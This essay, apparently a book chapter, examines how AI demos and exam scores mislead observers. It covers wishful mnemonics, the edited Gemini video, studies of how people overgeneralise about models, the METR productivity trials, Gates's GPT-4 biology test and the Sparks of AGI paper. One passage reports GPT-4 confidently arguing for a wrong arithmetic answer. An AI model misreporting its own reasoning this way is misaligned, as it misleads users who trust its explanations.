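Researchers can mislead themselves in the same way. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) complained about "wishful mnemonics", names for parts of a program that describe what the programmer hopes they do. The name doesn't change how the program runs, but McDermott argued that a programmer who calls the main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he was supposed to show, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself".

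McDermott proposed renaming the loop G0034 and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it carried out part of the process of understanding. *Truly Part of You*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, repeats another of his examples. A program might store the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking an item labelled HAPPINESS to one labelled STATE-OF-MIND. If the second item is renamed G1073, the program contains only a link between happiness and G1073, which nobody would mistake for knowledge of the mind. McDermott defended AI research's willingness to explore weird ideas. *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (Paine, 2009) summarises McDermott's paper as an attempt to keep the field credible by ending its sloppy thinking.

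Mitchell applies the criticism to tests as well as programs. Researchers have named benchmarks after the skills they hope to measure, such as "reading comprehension" and "general language understanding". When models outscored people on these tests, news outlets announced in headlines that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But the tests covered only a limited version of each skill, and models could often do well by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions.

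Experts may say that such words are just shorthand, and that nobody at IBM believed its Watson system read medical texts as a doctor does. Mitchell replies that the shorthand misleads the public and the press, and can shape how experts think about their own systems without their noticing. Her reply is plausible, but avoiding such words can also make a description harder to follow, as with an account of a chess program that never mentioned a move or a threat.

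Calling a task "charades" can make AI seem either less or more capable than it is. In 2021, Mitchell used the game as an example of something far beyond AI at the time, citing the psychologist Gary Marcus on the acting, language skills and insight into other minds that it requires. Two years later, Chen showed Gemini still frames of a man acting out a film, and it correctly named *The Matrix* and the scene in which the hero dodges bullets. Anyone who had thought charades was impossible for AI would have had to reconsider. But Gemini did no acting, Chen's prompt told it that the answer was a film, and the pose is so famous that its training data probably contained many pictures of it. The claim that "Gemini can play charades" would therefore be a wishful mnemonic. It is more accurate to say that Gemini named a well-known film from stills of a man imitating it, which is still impressive.

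McDermott's test works well on demos. An observer can replace each flattering verb with a plain account of the system's inputs and outputs, then see how impressed she still is. For the map scene, "invented a game" becomes "received the rules and two examples, then wrote a clue about Australia and judged whether a finger was pointing at it". Described this way, Gemini no longer looks inventive, but it still shows an ability to interpret the picture.

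### Preparation and deception

Newell saw fakery as a range running "from fraud through puffery to convenience". One way to place an edit on that range is to ask whether the audience would judge the claim differently if the presenter explained the edit. If Google had claimed only that Gemini could recognise a game in photographs, cutting the delays would have been a convenience. But the film presented a conversation at normal speed, so the cut misled viewers about how quickly Gemini responded, which was one of the main things they thought they were learning.

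By this standard most rehearsal is harmless. The accountant wants to know whether the agent can reconcile her books, and she learns nothing about that from a dead projector or a program that won't start. Visitors have little time, and an unprepared presenter may spend all of it on a fault that his engineers could have fixed the day before. Freezing a tested version also lets the presenter say exactly what he showed, and lets somebody else run the same version later.

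Rehearsal can hide how much preparation a demonstration needed. If founders spend a week adjusting their agent to one month's books, it may reconcile those books without help on the day and still be useless to a firm with new books every month. The founders could say how long the preparation took and whether a customer would have to repeat it.

It is harder to establish whether a presenter meant to deceive, and the Gemini case offers evidence for both answers. Google published many of the prompts on the day the film came out, which a company determined to hide how it made the film would be unlikely to do, but it put the link where a casual viewer wouldn't see it. The audience's mistake is the same whatever Google intended. TechCrunch's reporter thought nobody would have objected if the film had opened with a statement that it was a stylised version of interactions researchers had tested,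 which is almost the same as Newell's rule.

Newell also wanted visitors to leave with something on paper. A fact sheet would preserve the qualifications that presenters tend to gloss over, and a "protocol" would record the exact exchange between the person and the system. Chen's post was close to a protocol for several scenes in the film, but it didn't explain the duck drawing, as TechCrunch pointed out, and it didn't give the number of attempts behind any of the answers.

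## How observers generalise from a few examples

A visitor who takes home Newell's complete protocol still knows only what the system did in one exchange, so she has to generalise to predict what it will do with her own work. In his essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks explained why this goes wrong. He distinguished performance, which is what a system does on a particular task, from competence, the wider ability we would expect of a person who did that task equally well. A person who can say that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also say what shape a Frisbee is and roughly how far someone can throw one. The image-labelling programs of the time could produce the caption but could not answer those questions.

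Brooks argued from examples. Researchers have since measured how people generalise about AI systems and compared their expectations with what the systems do.

### The human generalisation function

A person who sees a model answer one question forms a belief about whether it could answer another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this step the human generalisation function and write it as

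b(x | x′, f)

Here f is the model, x′ is the question she has seen it answer, and b is her belief, between 0 and 1, that it would answer a different question, x, correctly. The effect of the example is b minus her earlier belief about x. If the accountant sees an agent match a payment to an invoice, and her confidence that it can handle a refund rises from 50 to 70 per cent, the effect is 20 percentage points.

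The researchers surveyed people online. Each respondent estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered another question, and then revised the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two widely used benchmarks, covering subjects from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most answers did not change respondents' estimates. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change beliefs, and used more of those pairs in later rounds. They collected 18,972 examples. Because the later rounds favoured pairs likely to change beliefs, the dataset overstates how often people generalise, though it still shows how they do so.

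People generalised in fairly consistent ways. Given one pair of questions that changed people's beliefs and one pair that didn't, BERT identified the pair that did about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a method that used only whether the first answer from the model being judged was right. BERT also predicted that a wrong answer would change beliefs 46 per cent of the time and a right one only 32 per cent. One respondent explained a change of mind by writing that the model "had a problem with an easy question".

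These habits often misled people about Llama-2, Meta's language model. Respondents who saw it calculate an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got the arithmetic wrong. It also tracked football players swapping positions in one puzzle but failed an almost identical one. In a smaller survey, Vafa and colleagues showed people unlabelled answers from humans and models to chemistry and logic questions. Respondents predicted the humans' other answers more accurately than the models', which suggests that the way people generalise works better for humans than for language models.

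### How a better model can serve users worse

On a benchmark, a model that gets everything right that its rival does, and some further questions too, cannot have a lower score. Outside a benchmark, people choose what to use each model for, and they may choose badly. The success rate they experience is then

the sum over all questions of h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

where t is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and h is the share of the model's work that consists of question x. Since h depends on what people believe about the model, the better model can come out behind.

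Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker one can do nothing else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each type. She sees that the weaker model can only do arithmetic, so she gives it just those questions and gets 100 right answers. She assumes that the stronger model can do all mathematics, so she gives it all 300 and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Her success rate is 100 per cent with the weaker model and 67 per cent with the stronger one. She is worse off with the stronger model only if a wrong answer does her more harm than an extra right answer does her good. That is likely if she is designing a bridge, but not if she can check each answer in a few seconds.

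The evidence that this happens with real models is weaker. The researchers scored how well eight models matched beliefs that BERT had helped to estimate. For a user who relies on a model whenever she thinks it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right, GPT-4 scored best, with 0.569, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored 0.466. For a user who demands 99 per cent confidence, GPT-4 came last with 0.379 and Alpaca came first with 0.392. The paper concludes that larger models can induce false confidence.

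That gap is small, and the score probably supports a narrower conclusion. At the 99 per cent setting, almost all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, so the score mainly measures how much people doubted those answers. On average, people thought the wrong answers had a little over a 60 per cent chance of being right, whichever model was answering. The calculation also divides by the total weight of the mistakes, so making fewer of them barely improves GPT-4's score. A user who gave both models the same questions would still have seen fewer errors from GPT-4.

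### Tasks that are hard for people

Success on a hard task is good evidence of wide ability in a person. Suppose a strong student gets 95 per cent of easy questions and 60 per cent of hard ones right, while a weak student gets 80 per cent and 10 per cent right. The strong student is six times as likely as the weak one to get a hard question right, but only about 1.2 times as likely to get an easy one right. The weak student is four times as likely as the strong one to get an easy question wrong, but only 2.25 times as likely to get a hard one wrong. A teacher therefore learns most about a student's ability from correct answers to hard questions and mistakes on easy ones.

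Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people apply the same reasoning to AI. Observers know roughly how hard a task is for people but not how hard it is for the machine, so they let the first stand in for the second, at least partly. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection, and represent it as

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

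where λ runs from 0, for no projection, to 1, for complete projection.

One study tested the August 2023 version of ChatGPT on 414 multiple-choice mathematics questions from international school tests. It measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82 per cent correctly, and its success rate was about the same on questions people found easy as on those they found hard.

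The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers after watching short recordings of it writing a cover letter, explaining wormholes and attempting a logic puzzle, which were in effect a demo. On average, they gave it about a 90 per cent chance of answering the easiest questions correctly and 65 per cent for the hardest. They overrated it on questions that were easy for people and underrated it on the hard ones.

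Seeing ChatGPT answer one question also affected how people expected it to do on another. According to the paper's estimates, a correct answer to one of the hardest questions raised their confidence by about 13 points more than a correct answer to one of the easiest. A mistake on an easy question lowered it by about 5 points more than a mistake on a hard one. Both reactions would make sense when judging a student, but ChatGPT's success was almost unrelated to how difficult people found the question.

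A presenter who shows a model solving an olympiad problem can therefore make it seem more capable than the result justifies, and a sceptic who shows it miscounting the letters in a word can make it seem less capable. The same paper reports a field experiment with a chatbot that gave parenting advice. Potential users lost trust in the chatbot and became less willing to use it again after seeing answers that were no less informative than others but further from what a person would have expected. Making an AI seem human may therefore backfire, because it encourages people to judge its mistakes as they would a person's.

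The mathematics results come from an old model, and Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that a task's difficulty for humans never predicts AI performance. If a newer model's mistakes follow the human pattern more closely, the same reasoning will mislead people less.

### Expecting a model to choose as people would

Many uses of AI involve decisions with no correct answer, such as how much risk to take with someone's savings. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports an experiment in which 300 Americans made nine economic decisions for real money. The participants then predicted the average choice an AI chatbot would make for a human user. They earned a bonus for coming within 10 per cent of the average for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

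| Decision | People's own average | Their prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, if the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Number chosen in a contest to guess two-thirds of the average | 51 | 49 | 24 |

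The researchers measured accuracy on a scale from 0, where the average prediction matches what people chose, to 1, where it matches what the AI chose. All nine results fell between 0.08 and 0.20. In the bet with a 35 per cent chance of winning, people expected the AI to bet more than they did, but it bet much less. That prediction still scored above 0 because the scale measures only distance, not direction.

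Participants also expected the AI to resemble them personally. Someone who gave away ten tokens more than another participant predicted that the AI would give away about 3.5 more. In a second experiment, 300 new participants predicted other people's choices instead. Their own preferences influenced their predictions slightly more on average than in the first experiment, and more strongly in six of the nine decisions. But their average predictions were much more accurate, probably because people do resemble one another.

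He and colleagues also show how this mistake can leave a user worse off when an AI improves. Suppose a user can make a rough guess, with an average loss of 1, or let the AI decide, with a loss equal to the square of the gap between its choice and the best one. She thinks this gap is half its true size. If the gap is 2.1, she expects the AI's choice to give her a loss of 1.05², or about 1.1, so she makes the guess herself. A developer then reduces the gap to 1.9. She now expects a loss of about 0.9 and lets the AI decide, but her true loss is 1.9², or about 3.6. She loses more than three times as much as before, even though the AI has improved, because a good demonstration of the new version persuaded her to use it before it was good enough.

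### When wide generalisation is reasonable

Brooks was writing about programs built for a single job. A general-purpose model that captions the Frisbee photograph today can also discuss the shape of a Frisbee and how far people throw them, so an observer would be right to infer these abilities from the caption. People who learned to expect nothing beyond the demonstrated task will now often underrate what a model can do.

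Generalising also becomes safer as models improve, even when the reasoning behind it is poor. If a model answers 97 per cent of one kind of question correctly, an observer who sees one correct answer and expects another will nearly always be right. For users who accept 50 per cent confidence, GPT-4 matched people's expectations better than any of the smaller models did, which fits this argument.

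But this argument only covers kinds of work on which the model does well, and observers can't always tell which kinds those are. Claude Fable 5, for instance, is strong at reasoning and coding but failed almost all of the visual puzzles described earlier. Observers can reasonably expect a model that explains one legal clause well to explain another, but they need separate tests to find out whether it can read a badly drawn diagram or keep track of a long negotiation without an error.

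### Results that observers don't see

A presenter chooses examples to impress, whereas the researchers in most of these experiments chose them for study. People watching a demonstration therefore have to allow for what the presenter left out. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested whether people allow for missing examples when they know exactly how the selection works.

A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Participants estimated the average of the six and earned more for accuracy. They first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side of 100 they had guessed, and added others only if needed to reach a minimum of three. Participants had to answer questions about these rules correctly before beginning.

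Suppose a participant sees 130, guesses that the average is above 100, and then sees 110, 130 and 150. The four visible numbers average 130, but the two missing numbers must be below 100, so each is 70 on average. The best estimate of the average of all six is therefore (520 + 140) / 6, or 110. A participant who forgets the missing numbers and answers 130 makes the same mistake as the observer who stays at 82 per cent after seeing the best of ten attempts.

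Enke found that many participants ignored the numbers missing from their screens. Answers were noisy, but among participants who followed a stable rule, 87 per cent either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them completely. A comparison group had the same information but saw a 70 or 130 in place of each missing number, and their answers were significantly different.

People apparently didn't think of the hidden numbers. When Enke made the visible numbers harder to average, more people ignored the hidden ones, even though those were no harder to work out. An on-screen reminder to think about the hidden numbers cut the neglect by about half. A demo may distract its audience in the same way, because people trying to follow an unfamiliar program have less attention left for the attempts they aren't seeing. The accountant can easily remind herself by asking what happened in the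 other 199 months.

People make a similar mistake when they learn from each other's investments. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong evidence of selection neglect in an investment game, and the bias was worse when the other players were more sophisticated. This is probably because skilled investors pass over bad projects, so the results others see look better. A developer who knows exactly which tasks suit his system can bias his audience in the same way by demonstrating only those tasks.

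### Silence as bad news

Economic theory gives a more optimistic account of audiences. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both published in 1981, showed that a rational buyer may assume the worst about a product when its seller withholds information about its quality.

Suppose five start-ups sell agents with success rates of 15, 35, 55, 75 and 95 per cent, and each can publish its rate but can't lie about it. If none of them publishes, buyers will assume the average, 55 per cent, so the two best start-ups gain by publishing. Buyers will then assume that the others have a rate of 35 per cent, the average of the remaining three, so the start-up with 55 per cent publishes too. The average of the last two is 25 per cent, which gives the start-up with 35 per cent a reason to publish.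 Only the worst start-up is still silent, and buyers can infer that its rate is 15 per cent.

This result requires the seller to know the success rate, and buyers to know that he knows it. Publishing the rate must be cheap, and buyers must be able to detect a lie. They must also understand the seller's motives and work out fully what they imply.

These conditions are most nearly met when a large AI developer releases a model without reporting its score on a well-known benchmark that rivals report. Such a company can easily afford to run the test, outsiders can often repeat it, and professional buyers will notice the omission. The omission is then fairly good evidence that the score was disappointing.

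A private demo meets few of the conditions under which an audience can assume that undisclosed results are bad. A small start-up may not report its success rate because it never measured it. Outsiders cannot check a developer's claim about how many attempts came before the one shown. A developer may also keep results secret to protect its methods or because they describe a dangerous ability. In that case, the hidden results may be better than the ones it shows, and an audience that always assumed the worst would underrate the system.

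Even when the conditions hold, people don't reason as the theory predicts. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes an experimental game in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and either reported it truthfully or said nothing. The receiver earned more by guessing the number accurately, and the sender earned more when the guess was high. In theory, every sender with a number above 1 should report it. In the experiment, senders reported high numbers and withheld low ones, and many receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing. On average, senders had predicted these guesses accurately, so withholding low numbers made sense for them.

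Receivers became more sceptical when they repeatedly learned the true number after guessing. A procurement officer who buys software every year gets some of this feedback, but a guest at a single demo usually doesn't and may never find out what the presenter left out.

### Whether expertise protects

A study by He and colleagues found no evidence that participants who had used AI more were better at predicting its choices or projected themselves onto it less. The participants were ordinary users, though, and specialists might do better.

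*Position* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024), a paper criticising exaggerated claims about artificial general intelligence, argues that researchers are vulnerable to this too. It discusses a 2023 study that became popular online because it seemed to show that language models had learned maps of the world. The study's researchers had predicted the locations of places from the models' internal activity. Altmeyer and colleagues gave an untrained network a noisy version of the coordinates, mixed with irrelevant data, and recovered a rough map in the same way. Their result shows that finding a map this way is weak evidence of understanding, though it doesn't prove that language models lack an internal map. They argue that researchers also have commercial and professional reasons to believe the more exciting interpretation.

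*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. Before starting, the programmers forecast that AI would cut the time they needed by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they thought it had cut the time by 20 per cent, but it had actually increased the time by 19 per cent.

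Software developers in a METR study expected that a task taking 100 minutes without AI would take 76 minutes with it. Afterwards, they believed it had taken about 80 minutes, but the measured figure was 119. Specialists in economics and machine learning made even less accurate forecasts for METR, predicting time savings of nearly 40 per cent.

These programmers used the tools on their own work, not on examples chosen by a presenter, and saw the failures. They still thought they had worked faster, although the tools had slowed them down. Their expertise may have helped them judge whether code was good, but they didn't know how long they would have taken without AI. Their belief that AI was helping may also have influenced their impressions. Altmeyer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did better at a task when they wrongly thought that an AI was assisting them. The programmers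 may also have found the work less tiring with AI and so assumed it was faster.

The trial involved a small group working on code they already knew thoroughly, with tools from early 2025, so it doesn't show that AI slows programmers in general. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a follow-up that METR began later in 2025. Programmers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4 per cent less. Both estimates were imprecise enough that AI could have had no effect or caused a modest slowdown.

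METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it. AI probably helped most on those tasks. METR therefore concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up more than it had a year before, but that its experiment could no longer measure by how much.

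## Private showings to prominent technologists and researchers

In 2022, OpenAI showed its language model GPT-4 to Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, at his house near Seattle. Gates had been judging software for more than forty years and, unlike most guests at a demonstration, had chosen the test himself months earlier.

Gates had been meeting OpenAI's staff since 2016. In a 2025 interview for Microsoft Research, he recalled that he hadn't expected the company's language models, even GPT-3, to learn the way a person can learn from a biology book and use that knowledge both to pass a test and to create new medicines. He therefore challenged OpenAI to build a model that could get a 5, the highest score, on the Advanced Placement (AP) biology exam, which American high-school students take for college credit. He wanted the model to do this without specific training on the questions. In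 his March 2023 essay *The Age of AI has Begun*, Gates explained that he picked this exam because it tests critical thinking as well as knowledge of facts. He expected the challenge to take OpenAI two or three years.

### The evening at Gates's house

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, came back within months. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history of the AI industry, describes a digital display on a stand outside the living room and an audience that included Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. When Brockman gave it 60 multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 got 59 right. According to Gates's essay, it then wrote outstanding answers to six open-ended questions, and an outside expert gave the exam a 5.

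In the 2025 interview, Gates said that when the model got one question completely wrong, the guests kept thinking they must be wrong, because the model had been so good. They later understood that early versions of GPT-4 were very weak at mathematics.

Their reaction was more reasonable than it sounds. If the model is right 98 per cent of the time and a guest 80 per cent, and their mistakes are independent, the model will be right in about 12 of every 13 cases where exactly one of them is. But if the question involves a calculation, and the model gets only half of such questions right, the guest will be right in four of every five such cases. The guests could learn little about the model's arithmetic from a long run of correct biology answers, and those answers made them less inclined to check it.

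The group also asked the model a question with no mark scheme: "What do you say to a father with a sick child?" Gates thought the answer was probably better than most people in the room would have given. Nobody scored it, and people who had just watched the model do very well on an exam were hardly neutral judges. A few guests could have written their own answers, and a parent could have ranked them blind along with the model's. Yet the answer was part of what Gates called a stunning experience, and he considered the model the most important advance in technology since the graphical user interface, which he first saw in a demo in 1980.

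### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI had between two and six months to prepare for the exam, depending on the account. In his essay, Gates dates the challenge to mid-2022 and the showing to September. In *Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates* (2023), a podcast episode with Sal Khan, the founder of the education non-profit Khan Academy, he gave the dates as June and early September and remembered about thirty people at his house. Metz and colleagues date the showing to 24 August, five months after the dinner at which Gates set the challenge. By 2025 Gates remembered a gap of about six months.

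The accounts also differ on who graded the answers. Metz and colleagues report that Chelsea Voss, an OpenAI researcher who had won a medal in an international biology olympiad, graded the multiple-choice section. Gates mentions only an unnamed outside expert. Both may be right, if Voss graded the multiple-choice section and the expert graded the written answers. It hardly matters if an employee grades multiple-choice answers, because anyone with the key would get the same total, but it would matter for an essay.

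Gates's own attitude varies most. In the essay, he wrote that he set the challenge because he was "so excited" about OpenAI's work. On the podcast, he said he had considered the model "kind of an idiot savant" and had told OpenAI he would pay no attention until it got a 5. A person can be excited about a project and still doubt it, and Gates was somewhere between a sceptic and an enthusiast. This matters because people are more impressed when a sceptic is won over than when an enthusiast approves.

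### What his challenge controlled

Gates picked the subject and the pass mark, and the guests saw the failure as well as the successes, so the evening was much closer to an evaluation than most demos are. If the questions were a fair sample of the exam, 59 right answers out of 60 rule out a success rate below about 92 per cent, by the 5 per cent standard used for the accountant's trials.

OpenAI still chose when to hold the meeting, so it could test the model in private and wait until the model was ready. Once the company asked for the meeting, a good result was very likely. Gates learned more from the date than from the score, because he had expected the model to take years and it was ready in months.

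It is less clear whether OpenAI met his condition about training. OpenAI approached Khan in the summer of 2022, and on the podcast Khan recalled its staff saying that they wanted the model to be very good at AP Biology and asking to use Khan Academy's large collection of questions to "either evaluate or train". Khan (2024), in *Brave New Words*, mentions only evaluation. Evaluating the model on these questions would have shown OpenAI roughly how it would perform at Gates's house, while training on them would have made the exam a poorer test of what the model could do unprepared. Neither account shows that OpenAI trained on them, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the company did no specific training for the exams it reports.

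Contamination could also have been accidental, since past questions are on the internet. In Khan's first demo, OpenAI used a question from the website of the College Board, which runs the exam. The technical report states that a minority of the exam problems were in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI scored each exam with and without those problems and reported the lower score. For AP Biology, it found an overlap of only about 1 per cent. A search for matching text can miss a reworded question, but a large effect seems unlikely here.

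Khan did more than Gates to rule out recall, giving GPT-4 follow-up tasks for which a memorised answer key would have been little help. When it answered his question correctly, he wondered if it had just been lucky, so he asked it to explain the answer, then to say why each of the other choices was wrong. He next asked it for a new question of the same standard, and then ten more.

### Biology among the other exams

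OpenAI's report gives results for dozens of exams, which show what Gates might have seen if he had picked another subject. The AP exams use a scale from 1 to 5, and the percentiles compare the models with human test-takers.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| AP Biology | 4 (62nd–85th percentile) | 5 (85th–100th) |
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 43 out of 150 (31st–33rd) | 87 out of 150 (99th–100th) |
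| AP Calculus BC | 1 (0–7th) | 4 (43rd–59th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |
| Uniform Bar Exam, for lawyers | 213 out of 400 (about 10th) | 298 out of 400 (about 90th) |
| AMC 10, a school mathematics contest | 36 out of 150 (10th–19th) | 30 out of 150 (6th–12th) |
| Codeforces, competitive programming | 260 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) |

GPT-4 got a 5 on nine of the fifteen AP exams in the report. If Gates had chosen English literature, it would have got a 2, no better than GPT-3.5. In psychology, art history or environmental science, GPT-3.5 would already have met his standard. He could not have known this in 2022, but his choice of subject largely determined whether the demonstration would impress him.

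GPT-3.5 also got a 4 in AP Biology, so the new model improved less on this exam than Gates's amazement suggests. It improved more on the olympiad, which is much harder. An exam with a maximum score of 5 can't distinguish a good student from a brilliant one, so it probably understated how much better the new model was at biology.

Outsiders could not fully check these scores. *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) notes that OpenAI's exam data weren't available, which made the results hard to replicate. It also cites evidence from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that OpenAI may have tested the model on its training data. But once GPT-4 was public, researchers could give it their own exams.

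*Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) tested GPT-4 on the June 2023 entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The exam was released after GPT-4, so contamination of the model's training data was almost impossible. GPT-4 got 49 of the 229 marks on the questions without pictures, or 21 per cent. Scaled up to the full exam, this score would still have put it ahead of 80 to 90 per cent of applicants. A high percentile can therefore make a model seem expert even when it loses about four-fifths of the marks.

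Percentiles can also exaggerate the difference between two models. *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 answered 51 per cent of questions correctly on a 2021 exam for trainee plastic surgeons, while GPT-4 answered 78 per cent correctly. The paper places GPT-3.5 in the 3rd percentile and GPT-4 in the 97th, because most of the 1,255 trainees scored in between. The improvement was real, and GPT-4 also did better on other tests. *Generative AI Takes a Statistics Exam* (2025) reports that GPT-4 passed every statistics exam in an earlier comparison, including the AP one, while GPT-3.5 passed none at a pass mark of 70 per cent.

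Even a fair exam score is weak evidence of how useful a model would be at work, because examiners don't test skills that they can take for granted in people. Sébastien Bubeck, a machine-learning researcher then at Microsoft, gave an example in *AI Frontiers* (2023), a Microsoft Research podcast interview. GPT-4 had beaten every human user of a website that offers mock interviews for Amazon programming jobs. He thought it would be misleading to conclude that Amazon could hire it, because the interviews don't test whether a candidate can remember anything from one day to the next.

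In the 2025 interview Bubeck, who had since moved to OpenAI, called the American medical licensing exam a great test for people but not for AI. He described a study in which doctors diagnosed about 75 per cent of cases correctly, ChatGPT alone 90 per cent, and doctors using ChatGPT only 80 per cent. Gates had hoped for a model that could use its knowledge of biology to create new medicines. The exam was good evidence that GPT-4 had the knowledge, but it didn't test whether the model could use it to create medicines.

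### Bubeck's counterexample

Gates soon used GPT-4 to test Bubeck's doubts. Bubeck hadn't been impressed by GPT-3, which he thought was imitating the web. In 2021 OpenAI's first image generator, DALL-E, shocked him by drawing an avocado-shaped chair, and he accepted that such models had some grasp of concepts. He still believed that they couldn't reason, and he set out to prove it mathematically for autoregressive transformers, models such as GPT-4 that write text one small piece at a time.

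After a year, Bubeck had a result worth showing, and he took it to a meeting with Gates and Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research. He presented a problem that he said no language model would ever be able to solve. Gates mentioned that OpenAI had recently been at his house with a new model, GPT-4, and suggested trying the problem on it. GPT-4 solved it on the spot. Bubeck said in 2025 that this changed his life.

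Bubeck was right to change his mind after one success, because he had claimed that success was impossible, and a single example is enough to refute that. The usual reasons for distrusting a demo also mostly didn't apply. OpenAI couldn't have rehearsed a problem that Bubeck had brought to support his own argument, and nobody had picked the best of many recordings. Bubeck knew the problem well enough to judge the answer, and he stood to lose a year's work if it was correct.

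The result showed that his argument contained a mistake or relied on an assumption that didn't hold for GPT-4, but it didn't show how widely the model could reason. To conclude that the model had reasoned, he also needed to believe that the problem required reasoning. He could have saved his theory by deciding that the problem was easier than he had thought, but a researcher who does that whenever a machine succeeds can never find out that he was wrong. He had also chosen the problem beforehand as a clear case of one that required reasoning.

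The story is weaker evidence for others than for Bubeck, because he told it without saying what the problem was. His listeners have to trust his judgement of how hard it was and whether a solution could have been online.

### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

Bubeck and his colleagues then spent several months experimenting with GPT-4. In March 2023 they published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 155-page paper in which they argued that the model was a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do anything the human brain can do.

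The team chose not to rely on standard benchmarks. Bubeck explained in *AI Frontiers* that they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data, so they couldn't tell whether the data included a given test. BIG-bench, a large Google-led collection of tasks, had a secret code in its files to help detect this, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. OpenAI confirmed that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into the training data, and left the benchmark out of its results. Bubeck also thought the existing benchmarks were too easy for GPT-4 and measured too little of what it could do in a conversation.

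The researchers instead made up tasks that they thought nobody had put online. According to a New York Times report reprinted by Khaleej Times, they asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and it suggested spacing the eggs in three rows on the book and laying the laptop on top. For another task, it wrote a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

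GPT-4's most famous answer was a drawing of a unicorn. Bubeck, whose three-year-old daughter loved unicorns, woke up one night and asked GPT-4 to draw one in TikZ, a programming language for technical diagrams. The drawing was crude, but it had the right parts in the right places. He was confident that no such drawing existed online, though this is hard to confirm without seeing the training data. The team then deleted the lines of code for the horn and asked GPT-4 to turn the picture back into a unicorn, which it did. This second test is more convincing because a model might reproduce a finished drawing it had memorised, but here GPT-4 had to work out what was missing from an altered one.

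These tests were a sensible response to contamination, but they had the same problems as a demonstration. The researchers invented tasks as they went along and judged many of the answers by eye, so their examples don't establish a success rate. Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, noted that they acknowledge in the paper's introduction that their "subjective and informal" approach may not meet rigorous scientific standards.

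Bubeck was also open about GPT-4's weaknesses, and called it "a very uneven system" in mathematics. It couldn't prove new theorems or plan ahead. When he gave it a sum and asked which single digit to change to get a different total, it picked a digit without trying the alternatives, then produced an argument for its wrong answer.

Bubeck was less cautious about GPT-4's programming, which he called "absolutely superhuman". OpenAI's own table, published the same month, doesn't support this. GPT-4 scored below the 5th percentile on Codeforces. On Leetcode, where programmers practise for job interviews, it solved 31 of 41 easy problems but only 3 of 45 hard ones. It may well have aced the mock interviews, since companies tend to ask familiar kinds of questions. Bubeck drew too wide a conclusion from the real successes he had seen, much like the people in the experiments on generalisation.

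### Why outsiders could not settle the argument

Sap accused companies of turning the research paper into a form of publicity. According to University of Illinois' *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), the computer scientist Talia Ringer thought the paper reported interesting phenomena but then made "some really over-the-top claims". Ringer warned that such claims encourage people to trust deeply flawed systems. The psychologist Alison Gopnik doubted that GPT-4's text came from anything like human reasoning, and said that everyone, including experts, tends to see complicated machines as human.

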